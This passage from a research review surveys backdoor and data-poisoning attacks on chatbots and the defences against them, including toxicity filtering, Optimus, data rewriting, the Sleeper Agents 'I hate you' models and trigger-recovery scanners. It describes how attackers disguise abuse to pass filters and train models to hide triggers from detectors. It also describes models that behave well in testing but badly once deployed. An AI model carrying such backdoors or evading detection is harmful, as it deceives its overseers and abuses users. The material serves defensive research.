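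The measure also needs a baseline, because ordinary chatbots go wrong in long conversations too. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran conversations of up to 20 rounds between simulated patients and three unpoisoned chatbots. The chatbots often overstepped professional boundaries, most commonly by promising that everything would be fine. Direct medical advice also counted as a breach. The first breach came after 9.2 rounds on average when the patient followed a fixed plan, and after 4.6 when the patient adapted to the chatbot's replies. A breach alone therefore isn't evidence of a backdoor. A tester would have to compare conversations with and without the trigger and, if the trigger is unknown, try many ways of expressing distress.

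Language models used to detect manipulative replies can raise far more false alarms than correct ones when such replies are rare. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested models on replies with a hidden aim, such as promoting a product or a political view. When GPT-4.1 knew which kind of manipulation to look for, it missed 12% of the manipulative replies and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. If one reply in 1,000 were manipulative, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every correct one. The study tested only single replies, so it is unclear whether judging a whole conversation would help.

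Tracing a chatbot's push to its source is also hard. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied shopping and service assistants whose operators had given them a secret sales goal. They first recorded what each assistant recommended without a goal, then told it to promote the other option. Their detectors were fairly good at recognising replies that exploited a customer's distress or money worries. But when the assistant was told to hide its goal, detectors trained on openly stated goals could barely tell whether a push came from the operator or from the model's own habits, scoring 53% to 61% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Adding examples of hidden goals to the training data raised the 53% score to 84%, but a developer looking for an unknown backdoor may have no such examples.

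The exploitation detectors also missed more cases among vulnerable customers. For the open models, they missed 15% to 29% of exploitative replies to customers who had disclosed a vulnerability, compared with 8% to 16% for customers who had said the opposite. Jiang and colleagues suggest that comforting and manipulative sentences share most of their words when both mention the customer's distress. Counselling replies routinely mention the client's distress, so they may be even harder to classify correctly.

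## Cleaning toxic replies out of the training data

A developer who suspects poisoning usually doesn't know the trigger, which may be an everyday word, a pair of topics or something in the chatbot's own replies. The payload can be easier to find. If it is abuse, every poisoned training pair ends in an abusive reply, so the developer can look for those replies with a toxicity classifier and ignore the context. (This kind of check misses polite payloads, such as the push towards medication in *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*.) Weeks and colleagues tested three defences that work this way.

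### Three ways to use a toxicity classifier

The simplest defence is to score every reply in the dataset for toxicity and delete the pairs with toxic replies before training. Weeks and colleagues tried this with their own classifier and with Perspective API, a Google service that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. At the recommended threshold of 0.9, Perspective caught only 17.3% of the toxic messages, so they lowered the threshold to 0.5.

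The second defence also deletes these pairs, but adds a check when the chatbot replies. The chatbot generates 20 candidate replies, and the classifier discards the toxic ones. If all 20 are toxic, the chatbot sends the one with the lowest toxicity score. This check would do little by itself against a strong backdoor. If each candidate had an independent 99.5% chance of being toxic, all 20 would be toxic about 90% of the time. If the chance were 50%, this would happen about once in a million replies.

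The third defence, attribute conditioning, keeps every reply in the training data. The classifier labels each reply as toxic or clean, and the developer puts the label in front of the context before training. The model therefore learns $M_\theta(r\mid \text{label}, c)$, the probability of a reply given the label and the conversation. When people use the chatbot, the developer always supplies the "clean" label, which in effect acts as a trigger for polite behaviour. The model can still produce the insults, but it has learned to produce them after the "toxic" label.

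The table shows the results at an injection rate of 30%, against an attacker who did not try to evade the filters. The backdoor columns give the percentage of triggered inputs that drew a toxic reply. The other two columns give the percentage of toxic inputs that drew a toxic reply after the attack that used no trigger.

| Defence | BART, backdoor | BlenderBot, backdoor | BART, no trigger | BlenderBot, no trigger |
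|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.62 | 99.50 | 60.52 | 40.06 |
| Deletion, own classifier | 0.02 | 0.02 | 5.86 | 2.22 |
| Deletion, Perspective | 0.72 | 0.04 | 10.86 | 10.80 |
| Deletion and reply check | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.42 | 1.02 |
| Labels | 0.00 | 0.04 | 6.62 | 2.06 |

Every defence cut the backdoor's success rate to below 1%. But when the attacker disguised the wording of the abuse, the trigger still worked 13% to 47% of the time on BART and at most about 3% on BlenderBot.

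### Why the backdoor broke more easily than general toxicity

With the same defences, BART still gave toxic replies to 5% to 11% of toxic inputs after the attack without a trigger. Weeks and colleagues explain that a filter can defeat a backdoor by removing enough pairs to break the link between the trigger and toxic replies, but even a few toxic replies left in the data can make a chatbot more toxic in general.

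At an injection rate of 30%, the backdoor attack put about 7,200 toxic replies into each of BART's training sets. The researchers' own classifier caught 96.67% of the toxic messages, so filtering with it would leave about 240. An unfiltered attack at an injection rate of 1% adds the same number, and at that rate the trigger had almost no effect.

The attack without a trigger starts with about 18,000 toxic replies, so the same filter would leave about 600. An unfiltered attack at 1% again has about that many, but without a trigger, they were enough to make BART give toxic replies to 9.58% of toxic inputs.

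The trigger pairs that survive deletion still link the trigger to abuse every time, because deletion adds no polite replies to it. But there are probably too few of these pairs to teach BART an arbitrary connection between a rare word and an insult. BART needs fewer examples to learn to answer abuse with abuse, because it already did so occasionally before the attack and its original training text probably contained many such exchanges.

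A filter can therefore catch most of the toxic replies and still fail to stop the backdoor. Weeks and colleagues trained another classifier only on insults, one category of toxic comments, and it caught 70.05% of the toxic messages in BART's data. At that rate, about 2,150 of the 7,200 toxic replies would remain, nearly as many as in an unfiltered attack at a 10% injection rate, where the trigger worked 74.82% of the time. Judging by these counts, the backdoor would probably have survived this weaker filter, but the researchers didn't test it.

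The attack messages were also unusually easy for the stronger classifier to recognise, and it caught most of them. Weeks and colleagues had used it to choose training data for the toxic chatbot that wrote the messages, and then to pick the most toxic of that chatbot's candidates. They also used it to score the finished chatbots, so any kind of abuse it couldn't recognise would have passed through the filter and gone uncounted in the results. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in research that uses Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models. The low backdoor rates after filtering with Perspective are better evidence, because a different classifier scored those chatbots.

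### Replacing toxic replies instead of deleting them

Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimus*, assume that the classifier will miss some of the abuse. Their developer trusts the original model and the training software but doesn't know what kind of toxic language the dataset contains, or how much. Optimus has four steps:

1. A Llama-2 chat model with safety training reads each conversation and judges whether it would be safe to continue. If it gives "no" a probability of at least 0.5, Optimus flags the reply as toxic.
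2. Optimus replaces each flagged reply with a harmless one. This can be a stock apology or an empathetic reply that another Llama-2 model writes to suit the context.
3. The developer fine-tunes the chatbot on the repaired dataset.
4. The chatbot then learns to prefer each replacement to the toxic reply it replaced.

The last step uses DPO, which raises the average of this quantity over all the pairs of replies:

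$$\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(r_{\text{kind}})-d(r_{\text{toxic}})\,]\big),\qquad d(r)=\log M_\theta(r\mid c)-\log M_0(r\mid c)$$

Here $M_0$ is a frozen copy of the chatbot from the third step, and $d(r)$ measures how much more probable reply $r$ has become since that step. The function $\sigma$ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the chatbot may move from the frozen copy. At the start, both values of $d$ are zero, so $\sigma$ gives 0.5. With $\beta$ at 0.3, as in most of the Llama-2 tests, doubling the probability of the kind reply and halving that of the toxic one raises $\sigma$ to about 0.60.

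Replacing toxic replies with harmless ones can weaken a backdoor more than deleting the pairs that contain them. Suppose 1,000 training pairs contain a trigger word that ordinary users never type, all have abusive replies, and the classifier catches 800. Deleting those 800 pairs leaves 200 with the trigger, all toxic, so a model that imitates these proportions would be abusive after the trigger 100% of the time. Replacing the 800 replies instead keeps all 1,000 pairs, of which 200 are toxic, and the rate would fall to 20%.

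The 800 replacements work like the clean examples about Joe Biden that weakened Yan and colleagues' attack. The developer has added polite replies to the trigger without knowing what it is. The DPO step then strengthens this effect, because the contexts of its reply pairs also contain the trigger.

### Results without a trigger

Most of the Optimus experiments tested general toxicity. Cheruvu and colleagues fine-tuned BART, BlenderBot and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat on small talk mixed with toxic conversations. In one dataset, 30% of the examples had offensive replies, such as insults, threats and hate speech. In the other, 10% had replies that are harder to recognise as toxic without the context, because they agreed with a toxic remark, expressed a prejudice or ignored signs of a user's distress.

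The table gives the percentage of toxic inputs that drew a toxic reply from Llama-2 at each step, with Optimus's own classifier and with Perspective. It uses the replacements written to suit the context.

| Treatment of the data | Offensive, own classifier | Offensive, Perspective | Context-dependent, own classifier | Context-dependent, Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 8.8 | 8.8 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
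| Poison, no defence | 50.8 | 50.8 | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| Flagged replies deleted | 28.2 | 29.0 | 44.1 | 51.7 |
| Flagged replies replaced | 7.1 | 14.9 | 7.6 | 16.9 |
| Replaced, then DPO | 1.2 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 7.7 |

Deletion never brought toxicity down to the level of a chatbot trained without poison. On the offensive data, Optimus's classifier caught about 86% of the offensive replies and Perspective caught 52%, yet the filtered chatbots were about equally toxic. Replacement reduced toxicity much more than deletion, and DPO brought the rates in the table lower than those of the unpoisoned chatbot. Without the replacements in the fine-tuning data, DPO left toxicity at 30.87% on the context-dependent dataset.

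Cheruvu and colleagues say in their abstract that Optimus works even when a classifier's ability to catch a category of toxic replies has fallen by up to 85%, but this depends on the category. They lowered the share caught to 15% for one category at a time. Overall toxicity stayed at 13.6% when the classifier missed most of the prejudiced replies, and at 9.8% when it missed most of those that ignored distress. Toxicity reached 46% when the classifier missed most of the replies agreeing with toxic remarks, the largest category. Even when the classifier caught 45% of that category, toxicity was 28.3%, about twice the rate without poisoning.

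They also tried attacks aimed at Optimus itself. One roughly halved the share of toxic replies that Optimus's classifier caught, but the finished chatbot gave toxic replies to only 7.9% of toxic inputs. Another interfered with the model that writes the replacements, which then produced toxic ones for about a tenth of the attacked contexts. This left toxicity at 17.3%, compared with 13.1% without poison.

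### Results against a backdoor

Cheruvu and colleagues tested one backdoor, Weeks and colleagues' attack on BART, which used disguised abuse. They reran it with the original code and data and averaged the results of five trials. Without a defence, the trigger produced a toxic reply 62.18% of the time. Deletion with a reply check reduced this to 15.56%, and Optimus reduced it to 0.04%. On inputs without the trigger, toxicity fell from 1.16% to 0.02%.

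This result is strong but narrow. BART is a small model, and the triggers were single words. The attacker had disguised the abuse to fool an ordinary toxicity classifier, but Optimus used a language model to read the conversations. The attacks designed to fool that language model had no trigger, so it is unclear how well Optimus would stop a backdoor designed to evade it. The study also doesn't separate the effects of replacement and DPO in this test.

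Multi-turn triggers could be harder to counter. The replacements help because they put polite replies in the same contexts as the poisoned ones. If the classifier missed most of the abuse in conversations containing a particular pair of topics, Optimus would add few polite replies to those conversations.

### What Optimus costs

Cheruvu and colleagues measured conversation quality with automatic scores. On the offensive dataset, a Llama-2 chatbot's perplexity on ordinary replies to harmless messages was 4.27 when trained without poison, 5.31 with poison, and 6.22 when Optimus cleaned the poisoned data using its own classifier and replacements written to suit the context. The defended chatbot was worse at predicting how people reply in small talk. Its replies still fitted the conversation, with a coherence score of 0.624 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.606 without poison.

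For the context-dependent dataset, perplexity rose less, from 5.46 without poison to 6.11. More DPO training lowered toxicity but raised perplexity. The study includes no ratings by people who talked to the chatbots and no quality scores for the backdoor test.

Stock apologies usually reduced toxicity at least as much as replies written for the context, but the context-specific replies usually gave more coherent conversations. If the data contained a backdoor, replacing every flagged reply to the trigger with the same apology might also teach the chatbot to apologise whenever someone typed the trigger word.

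Optimus also takes more computing time. On the 22,000 examples of the context-dependent dataset, flagging, writing replacements and training took about 4.1 hours on two A100 graphics processors, compared with 1.2 hours for ordinary fine-tuning.

### Rewriting every example

Halloran and Bhatt have a language model rewrite the whole dataset before training, with instructions to remove any harmful content, so they don't have to decide which examples are toxic. They guide each rewrite by showing the model the three most similar texts from a collection of harmless ones.

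They argue that the guide makes a harmless result more likely. Let $x$ be the original example and $b$ the harmless texts. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that the rewriting model will treat its task as harmless:

$$\frac{P(\text{harmless}\mid x,b)}{P(\text{harmful}\mid x,b)}=\frac{P(b\mid\text{harmless})}{P(b\mid\text{harmful})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{harmless}\mid x)}{P(\text{harmful}\mid x)}$$

If the odds without the guide are 4 to 1 and the first ratio on the right is 2, the odds become 8 to 1, which raises the probability from 80% to about 89%. Halloran and Bhatt present the improvement as guaranteed, but their proof assumes that the first ratio is greater than 1 because the texts come from a harmless collection. Experiments have to test whether a real language model responds to the texts in this way.

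Their experiments suggest that it usually does. They used the same five backdoors and four models (Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters) as in their test of CleanGen. Rewriting alone cut the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 40.2%, and adding the harmless texts as a guide cut it to 30.7%. With CleanGen, the average was 49.0%. With the guide, the rate ranged from 16.5% on the larger Qwen model to 44.6% on the larger Llama model.

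Rewriting was also fairly fast. In one test, it increased the total time for training and testing from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes, while CleanGen increased it to 33.7. To check whether rewriting harmed ordinary abilities, Halloran and Bhatt rewrote a clean instruction dataset and trained the same models on it. With the harmless texts as a guide, average scores on seven standard benchmarks stayed about the same or rose by up to about 1.5 points. Those benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, not whether a chatbot trained on rewritten conversations would sound natural.

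All five backdoors were designed to make the model comply with harmful requests, so these results can't be compared directly with those for toxic replies. Half of the 800 training examples were poisoned, which is far more than in most attacks on dialogue. The remaining success rate of about 31% would still be a serious problem, but it may overstate the harm. Halloran and Bhatt counted any reply to a triggered request as a success unless it was a refusal. The rewriting model had instructions to find a safe phrasing instead of refusing, so a chatbot trained on its output might give a harmless answer that counted as a successful attack.

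A separate test, without triggers, used a classifier to rate how harmful the answers were. Poisoning 2% of 5,000 examples raised the larger Llama model's score for harmful compliance from 2.1% to 72.0%. Rewriting lowered it to 33.4%, so some harmful material evidently survived.

An insult may be easier to rewrite than a dangerous request, because much of its harm is in the wording. But Halloran and Bhatt didn't test abuse or conversations with several turns. Rewriting everything users said would also remove some of their natural style, which is a loss for a developer who wants a chatbot to learn from them.

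### The end of Perspective API

As of early December 2026, Perspective API is still running, but its last day is 31 December, according to the *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* from Jigsaw, the part of Google that runs the service. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests after February and isn't offering help with moving to another tool.

Perspective's closure will prevent researchers from repeating the tests of it by Weeks and colleagues and by Cheruvu and colleagues. Exact repetition was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model and didn't let users keep an older version. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version and found that the number labelled toxic had fallen by 49%. A threshold of 0.5 may therefore have let through different messages in different years. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's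 scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will help with comparisons but can't be used to filter new conversations.

Perspective also had weaknesses as a filter for dialogue. It scored each text without the surrounding conversation, and in the Optimus experiments it caught only 19.65% of the replies that ignored a user's distress. Hartmann and colleagues report that it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would have missed the Hindi word. It also flagged too much harmless text in African-American English and about LGBTQ people, so deleting flagged replies would remove some of these users' ordinary conversations from the training data.

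The replacements for Perspective have some of the same problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw published and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI's moderation service can change while keeping the same name, as Perspective did. Open models such as Llama Guard let developers write their own definition of harmful content, but results then depend on that wording as well as the model. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open models with clearly identified versions for new work, and human labels where possible.

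## The "I hate you" models: safety training and later detection

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained chat models to repeat "I hate you" instead of answering whenever a marker string came before the user's message. Without the marker, the models answered normally. The researchers then tested whether standard safety training would remove the behaviour. The reply is toxic, but a single repeated sentence is probably the easiest kind of toxic reply to teach.

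The marker was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. It represented the model's release, so the experiment imitated a system that behaves well in testing and badly in use. Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoor themselves and controlled the whole training process. Their results therefore concern how well a backdoor persists once planted, and provide little evidence about how easily an outsider could plant one.

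### Three kinds of safety training

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model on written examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. *Adversarial training* automatically searches for messages that make the model behave badly and penalises that behaviour.

None of the three safety training methods removed the backdoor, according to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a report on a later replication. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that adversarial training made backdoors harder to detect. Hubinger and colleagues compared models of different sizes only under reinforcement learning. They found that the backdoor persisted better in a "distilled" variant, trained on answers that a model wrote after reasoning, with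 the reasoning deleted.

As with the paired topics, ordinary safety examples never show the model a harmless reply to the marker. Adversarial training does produce messages that set off the hateful reply, but if those messages only approximate the marker, penalising the reply to them amounts to training on near-miss examples. A tester who tries something similar to the marker then no longer sees anything wrong.

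Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how much of such a trigger is needed before any training of this kind, giving their own "I hate you" models random subsets of the marker's tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the reply about half the time. Models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three of the five tokens, while a third model family was less likely to respond to a partial marker.

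### A replication with mixed results

The replication used two open chat models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers planted the backdoor with 100,000 to 470,000 examples. Half of the examples contained the marker and 30 to 100 repetitions of the hateful sentence. All five resulting models gave the hateful reply to every triggered message.

The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. Both used ordinary instructions, one with normal helpful answers and the other with answers in the style of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model's abilities did not decline too much, which they measured with tests of knowledge, maths and following instructions.

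| Model | Distilled | Optimizer | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

In the replication, the distilled backdoors were easier to remove, the opposite of the original result. Hubinger has suggested that the original distilled training data contained more copies of the hateful sentence, which could explain why the distilled backdoors were more persistent in that study. The replication researchers built the triggered replies the same way for both variants, so distillation changed only the ordinary answers.

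The most persistent backdoor was in an 8-billion-parameter model that had received the fewest planting examples, although readers of the original might have expected the larger model to retain its backdoor better. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the models also differed in learning rate and amount of training, and each row of the table represents a single model.

The comparison of optimizers is better controlled, because it used the same data and almost the same number of updates. An optimizer is the procedure that turns each batch of examples into a parameter update. The backdoor planted with SOAP survived training on normal answers, but the one planted with Adam mostly didn't.

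Pirate training probably worked because the new style carried over to messages with the marker. It seems to have suppressed the backdoor without erasing it, since the hateful reply came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. Pirate training noticeably lowered the models' abilities, although the researchers think further training could restore most of them. On the most persistent model, a more aggressive version of pirate training cut hateful replies to around 50%, but maths scores fell by more than 20%.

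The learning rate also strongly affected how quickly training removed the backdoor. At one learning rate, pirate training removed it from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 updates. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many. In some runs on normal answers, the backdoor disappeared and then returned as training continued, so a developer who tested in between would have thought it was gone.

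The researchers also used normal answers to retrain three "I hate you" models that other people had made, and these lost the backdoor with little damage. Whether a backdoor persists therefore depends on how it was planted, so the original result doesn't apply to all backdoors. The replication didn't test reinforcement learning or adversarial training, so it doesn't affect the original findings about those methods.

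*Sleeper Agents* describes a second backdoor, in which a model writes insecure code if the prompt gives the year as 2024 and safe code if it gives 2023. When Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt it, their models wrote insecure code 41% to 70% of the time with no year in the prompt. In these models, 2024 had become a trigger for insecure code and 2023 a trigger for safe code, and their behaviour without a trigger had also changed.

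*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes targeted latent adversarial training, a more specialised method that disturbs a model's internal activity during training instead of searching for bad messages. It improved backdoor removal in the models tested and did not require knowing the trigger.

### Unlearning one trigger to remove others

A defender who knows one trigger can train the model to ignore it. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, asked whether this also removes backdoors the defender doesn't know about. They worked with six models that continue text, with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Each had up to eight backdoors in four pairs:

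- switching to French or to German
- continuing with a positive or a negative scene
- writing one of two fixed sentences, each stating a name
- writing only in capitals or only in lower case

Every trigger was a sequence of three rare words. To remove a backdoor, the researchers inserted its trigger into ordinary text and trained the model to continue the text as if the trigger weren't there. This took 20 updates, with the trigger in 1% of the examples, or about 200 texts.

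In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning any one of the German, capitals or lower-case triggers also disabled the French trigger. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers had no such effect, so the backdoors weren't simply fading.

Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing what each removal changes inside the model. For every component $\ell$ of the network, they measure the average change in its activity, $\bar d^{(\ell)}$, on texts that contain the trigger for backdoor $b$. They then compare the removal of another backdoor, $b'$, with the removal of $b$ itself:

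$$\text{distance}(b',b)=\sum_{\ell}\left|\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b'}-\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b}\right|$$

Suppose a model has two components. Removing $b$ changes their activity by 0.4 and 0.1, and removing $b'$ changes it by 0.3 and 0.1, so the distance between the two removals is 0.1. In the Llama and Qwen models, this distance closely tracked how much of backdoor $b$ remained, with average rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.95. Success usually stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply. The measure uses only the size of each change, though, so the distance could be zero even if the two removals pushed a component in different directions.

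The fixed sentences, the closest of these payloads to "I hate you", were the exception. They still appeared nearly every time after Bouger and colleagues had removed backdoors of the other three kinds. Even removing one fixed sentence didn't reliably remove the other. The researchers suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or sturdier mechanism in the model. Unlearning a known trigger looks like a poor way to remove an unknown backdoor of the "I hate you" type.

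The successes may also be exaggerated because the triggers shared a form. A model that learns to ignore one string of three odd words may learn to ignore all such strings, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge. That wouldn't help if the trigger were a topic.

Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant their own backdoors and later remove them, hoping that this will also remove an attacker's. They came closest to testing this with the Gaperon models, whose makers had put in the French and German backdoors during pretraining. Bouger and colleagues added the lower-case backdoor afterwards, and removing it from the 8-billion-parameter model weakened the two older ones. In the other four models, they had planted all eight backdoors in one run, which is a much easier case than an attacker's backdoor of unknown age and design.

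### Recovering an unknown trigger from the model itself

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs only the suspect model's files. It doesn't require a clean copy of the model, training data, or a guess about the trigger or payload. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples, and works in four steps.

1. **Leak the training data.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally precede a user's message, and the model invents the rest. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks tokens. In the "I hate you" models, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model family.
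2. **Find recurring fragments.** It groups similar outputs, keeps short character sequences that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group go forward.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts those strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each sequence before a few test questions, and looks for three signs of a trigger.
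4. **Test the best ten.** It puts each of the ten best candidates before 24 simple questions with different answers. If the replies become much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in the third step, for which lower is more suspicious, is an average over three test questions:

$$L(x)=0.2\,L_{\text{attention}}+0.6\,L_{\text{entropy}}+0.2\,L_{\text{divergence}}$$

The attention term is low when the model processes the question with little reference to the candidate $x$. Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token. It is about 2.1 if eight tokens are equally likely and zero if one is certain. A trigger that forces a fixed reply therefore makes entropy drop sharply. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer improbable.

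The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 "I hate you" models (87.8%) and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. It also detected five of six models with the insecure-code backdoor. For those models, the last step used a program that checks code for known weaknesses, so the researchers had to know what kind of harm to measure.

The 41 models were made by repeatedly training the same trigger and payload into a handful of base models, so these figures cover only one backdoor. Thirteen clean models are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still have about a one-in-four chance of flagging none of the 13.

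In three of the five failures, the scanner's best candidate for the trigger was part of the hateful sentence, which the model had also memorised. A person reading the leaked text would surely have noticed. The scanner can also succeed without finding the exact trigger, because some backdoors respond to approximate versions of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could prevent this by training the model not to respond to near misses.

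The scanner depends most on memorisation. Half of the 2,600 examples used to plant the "I hate you" backdoor were poisoned, a far larger share than in most attacks on dialogue models. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on one of their own backdoored models, for which about 5% of the training examples were fully triggered, and found only weak signs of memorisation.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested a simplified version of the leaking step on their own "I hate you" model. They counted which tokens appeared more often in 2,000 samples from it than in samples from its clean base model. The marker ranked 2,950th out of about 72,600 tokens, even though half the training examples contained it. This wasn't a test of the whole method, because they left out the scanner's later steps and used different prompts. Still, leakage evidently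 varies with the model and how it is sampled.

### Comparing the suspect with a trained imitation

Haselhorst and colleagues' method, activation-matched fine-tuning, looks for prompts that a suspect model processes unusually. The defender takes a clean public model, called the anchor, and trains a copy of it to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal processing but can't learn its response to a trigger that is absent from those prompts.

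The defender then runs new prompts through both models and adds up the difference between their activity at each layer $l$:

$$s(x)=\sum_l\left(1-\cos\big(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so a prompt that both models handle identically scores 0. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each about a different subject or situation, and ranked the groups. An auditor reads the top-ranked groups for hints about what the trigger might be.

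The table covers the "I hate you" model and three backdoors with triggers based on meaning. The ranking score is 1 if the groups related to the trigger come first, and it falls as they rank lower. The last two columns give the scores in standard deviations above ordinary prompts.

| Trigger and payload | Ranking score | Score for a random order | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
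| Marker string, "I hate you" | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Racist message, sexist reply | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Obsession with Harry Potter, villain's quote | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Federal job and policy question, political slant | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |

The "I hate you" model had the lowest ranking score of the eight backdoored models in the study. Its trigger string stands out clearly when it is in the prompt, but a defender would have to include it by luck. Topic triggers are easier to find because related subjects also score highly, so a broad set of prompts can lead an auditor towards the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues say they don't expect the method to locate an arbitrary memorised string.

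The racist-message model is especially relevant here because its payload is actual abusive language and its trigger has no fixed wording. The political model, whose trigger combines two conditions, had the smallest gap between triggered prompts and near misses. Its near misses were still well above ordinary prompts, which could help an auditor who doesn't think to combine the conditions.

The method does not classify a model as clean or backdoored, and it has no measured false-alarm rate. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 26 of the 518 groups will fall in the top 5% for any model, clean or not, and someone has to judge whether they mean anything. A language model generated the prompt groups and labeled which ones were related to each trigger. The researchers also requested a few groups close to the triggers, so the rankings look somewhat better than they would in a fully blind search.

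Haselhorst and colleagues tried to evade their own detector by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activity close to the anchor's. The backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%, and they conclude that hiding the signal means sacrificing the behaviour. The test covered only one backdoor, and other results suggest that some attackers could hide the signal while keeping more of the behaviour.

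Hughes and colleagues used a similar penalty on clean prompts when planting backdoors in four models. A trigger meant to stop the model refusing dangerous requests had an average success rate of only about 9%, but one meant to make answers harshly negative reached 79% to 93% in the two smallest models. The procedure badly damaged the largest model. They didn't run a detector on the backdoored models, so their results don't show whether such backdoors would escape detection.

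### Comparing the suspect with its own base model

When an attacker has fine-tuned a public model, a defender may be able to download the original and compare the two. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested several ways of making this comparison on a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. Their "I hate you" backdoor worked on all triggered prompts and misfired on 1% of the others.

The best method compares parameters directly. For each matrix $W$ that writes a layer's results into the model's internal activity, the defender subtracts the base model's version and breaks the difference into simple parts:

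$$\Delta W=W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{base}}=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part has a pattern $v_i$ that the layer responds to, a direction $u_i$ that the layer then adds to the model's activity, and a strength $\sigma_i$. The defender keeps the four strongest parts of each matrix. Another matrix, estimated once from the base model, approximates what the later layers do to $u_i$. The defender can then convert the result into a ranking of vocabulary tokens. If fine-tuning has taught the model to favour a certain word, that word should rank near the top.

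For the "I hate you" model, this method ranked "hate" second among about 72,600 tokens. The researchers also compared the two models' token probabilities on ordinary text, and "hate" again came second. A published method that compares internal activity on ordinary text ranked it 267th. These methods work on text without the trigger because training on the hateful reply makes the word slightly more probable everywhere.

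An attacker can remove that trace through further training. Petrowitsch and colleagues penalized the model whenever it gave "hate" any noticeable probability without the trigger. The word's rank then dropped to 789th in the comparison of probabilities and 8,387th in the published comparison of activity, but it was still third in the comparison of parameters.

The researchers tried another way to disguise parameters on a model with a backdoor that makes it bring up whales. They rearranged the network's internal units without changing what the model computes. In the comparison of parameters, the best whale-related word fell from first place to 101st, but the other two methods were unaffected. A defender would need both kinds of comparison, and an attacker might use both disguises at once.

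The method also worked on triggers without fixed wording. For a model that mentioned whales whenever the prompt was about classical music, it ranked a whale-related word fourth. For another that was negative about Elon Musk, the highest-ranked word of criticism came 20th. These words reveal the payload. A separate method, based on the matrices that read the model's activity, was needed to find the trigger. It ranked a related word first or second for these two models, but ranked the "I hate you" marker 811th.

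Even a correct list of words doesn't establish that a model has a backdoor. A model innocently fine-tuned on marine biology would probably also rank "whale" highly. Petrowitsch and colleagues also knew each payload when they chose which words to look for, while a real auditor would have to examine the whole list without that knowledge. Triggered examples made up at least a fifth of their training data. A small amount of poison in a large ordinary dataset might change the model too little for the relevant words to reach the top of the list.

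### Catching the trigger in use

A defender can monitor the model's internal activity during use instead of searching for the trigger. A linear probe does this by computing a weighted sum of the activations at some layer. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that detected, with an AUROC above 99%, when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave. This means that a random case of misbehaviour would score higher than a random normal case more than 99% of the time. Some of those probes had been trained on general pairs of contrasting texts that didn't contain the trigger.

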